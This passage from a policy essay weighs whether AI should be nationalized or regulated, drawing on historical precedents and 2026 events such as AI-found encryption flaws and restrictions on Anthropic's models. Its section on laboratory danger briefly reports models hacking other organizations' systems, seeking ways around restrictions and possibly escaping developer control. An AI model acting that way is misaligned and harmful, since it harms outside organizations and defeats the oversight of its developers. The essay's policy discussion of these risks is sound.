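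In the 1970s the NSA would have regarded knowledge of encryption flaws as its own. Now Anthropic and OpenAI have such knowledge, which the government badly wants to control, and they have decided for themselves to share it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes this knowledge as becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult.

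The closest precedent is from the early 1980s, when cryptography researchers voluntarily sent papers to the NSA before publication. That worked partly because the field was tiny. This time officials also got early warning, without the government having to own either company, and they used it to urge a faster move to newer encryption standards.

The public warnings were confused. On December 2, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the administration and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm the markets.

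Advocates of state leadership can fairly object that the arrangement depended on the companies' goodwill. A less careful company might have sold the discovery or published it. A legal duty to report such findings would solve most of that problem, and is much milder than a takeover. Public ownership wouldn't have contained the mathematics either. Two companies reached it separately within months, so a third, possibly outside the United States, may do so soon. AI resembles cryptography in how easily it can be copied, and the state lost control of cryptography despite starting with a greater advantage there than in any of the other cases.

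### Civilian use

Hardly any civilians used atomic energy when Congress gave the government a monopoly on it in 1946, but Anthropic's models had hundreds of millions of users when the June directive arrived. In this respect AI is more like telephone service in 1918, whose customers quickly noticed when the government raised rates, or encryption in the 1990s, when American companies complained about lost sales. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, while it took more than two decades to give up most of its controls on encryption exports.

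That difference may be due more to Anthropic's cooperation than to its customers, and wide use doesn't always protect a technology from restriction. People who bought encryption generally wanted more of it, but many Americans who use AI also fear it. A poll for the newsletter Transformer, which Hashim and colleagues summarize, found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Aviation in the 1920s also frightened its potential customers, who wanted safer planes rather than no planes. Wide civilian use mainly favors regulation, because reserving AI for the state would take away something that people and companies already depend on.

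### War or emergency

The June measures followed the historical pattern in which peacetime danger leads to something like licensing. Officials were reacting to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The United States also fought Iran in 2026, but unlike in 1917, the government didn't use the war to take over the industry. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in particular companies without clear rules.

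This fits the prediction of soft nationalization better than Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government project. But the pattern implies that a larger war could change this quickly. Josephus Daniels and Albert Burleson both wanted control of a technology for years before a war made it possible. Officials who have spent 2026 working out how to hold back a model would know what to ask Congress for in an emergency, and a major cyberattack that used AI might have the same effect as a war. The lack of an emergency therefore favors regulation for now, but it is weak evidence of what would happen in a conflict with China.

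### A danger that begins inside the laboratory

AI also differs from the machines in the historical cases in that it can act in ways nobody instructed. A radio or an aircraft could fail, but it didn't look for a way around a restriction. The Center for American Progress cites several incidents, disclosed by companies in 2026, in which models hacked other organizations' systems.

The closest comparison is recombinant DNA. Biologists feared that an altered organism might escape before anyone had decided to release it, so they took precautions inside the laboratory. If the danger from AI begins during testing, a license required only before release comes too late. This is the best argument for the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use.

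The risk that an AI model will escape its developers' control is a weak argument for state ownership, because such a model would be no less dangerous if its developers worked for the state. Critics of the arms makers blamed the profit motive, so they had a reason to think a public owner would behave differently. Competition for profit may also make AI companies careless, and a government project could relieve some of that pressure. But a government laboratory would need outside inspectors as much as a private one, and the Atomic Energy Commission usually managed to avoid them.
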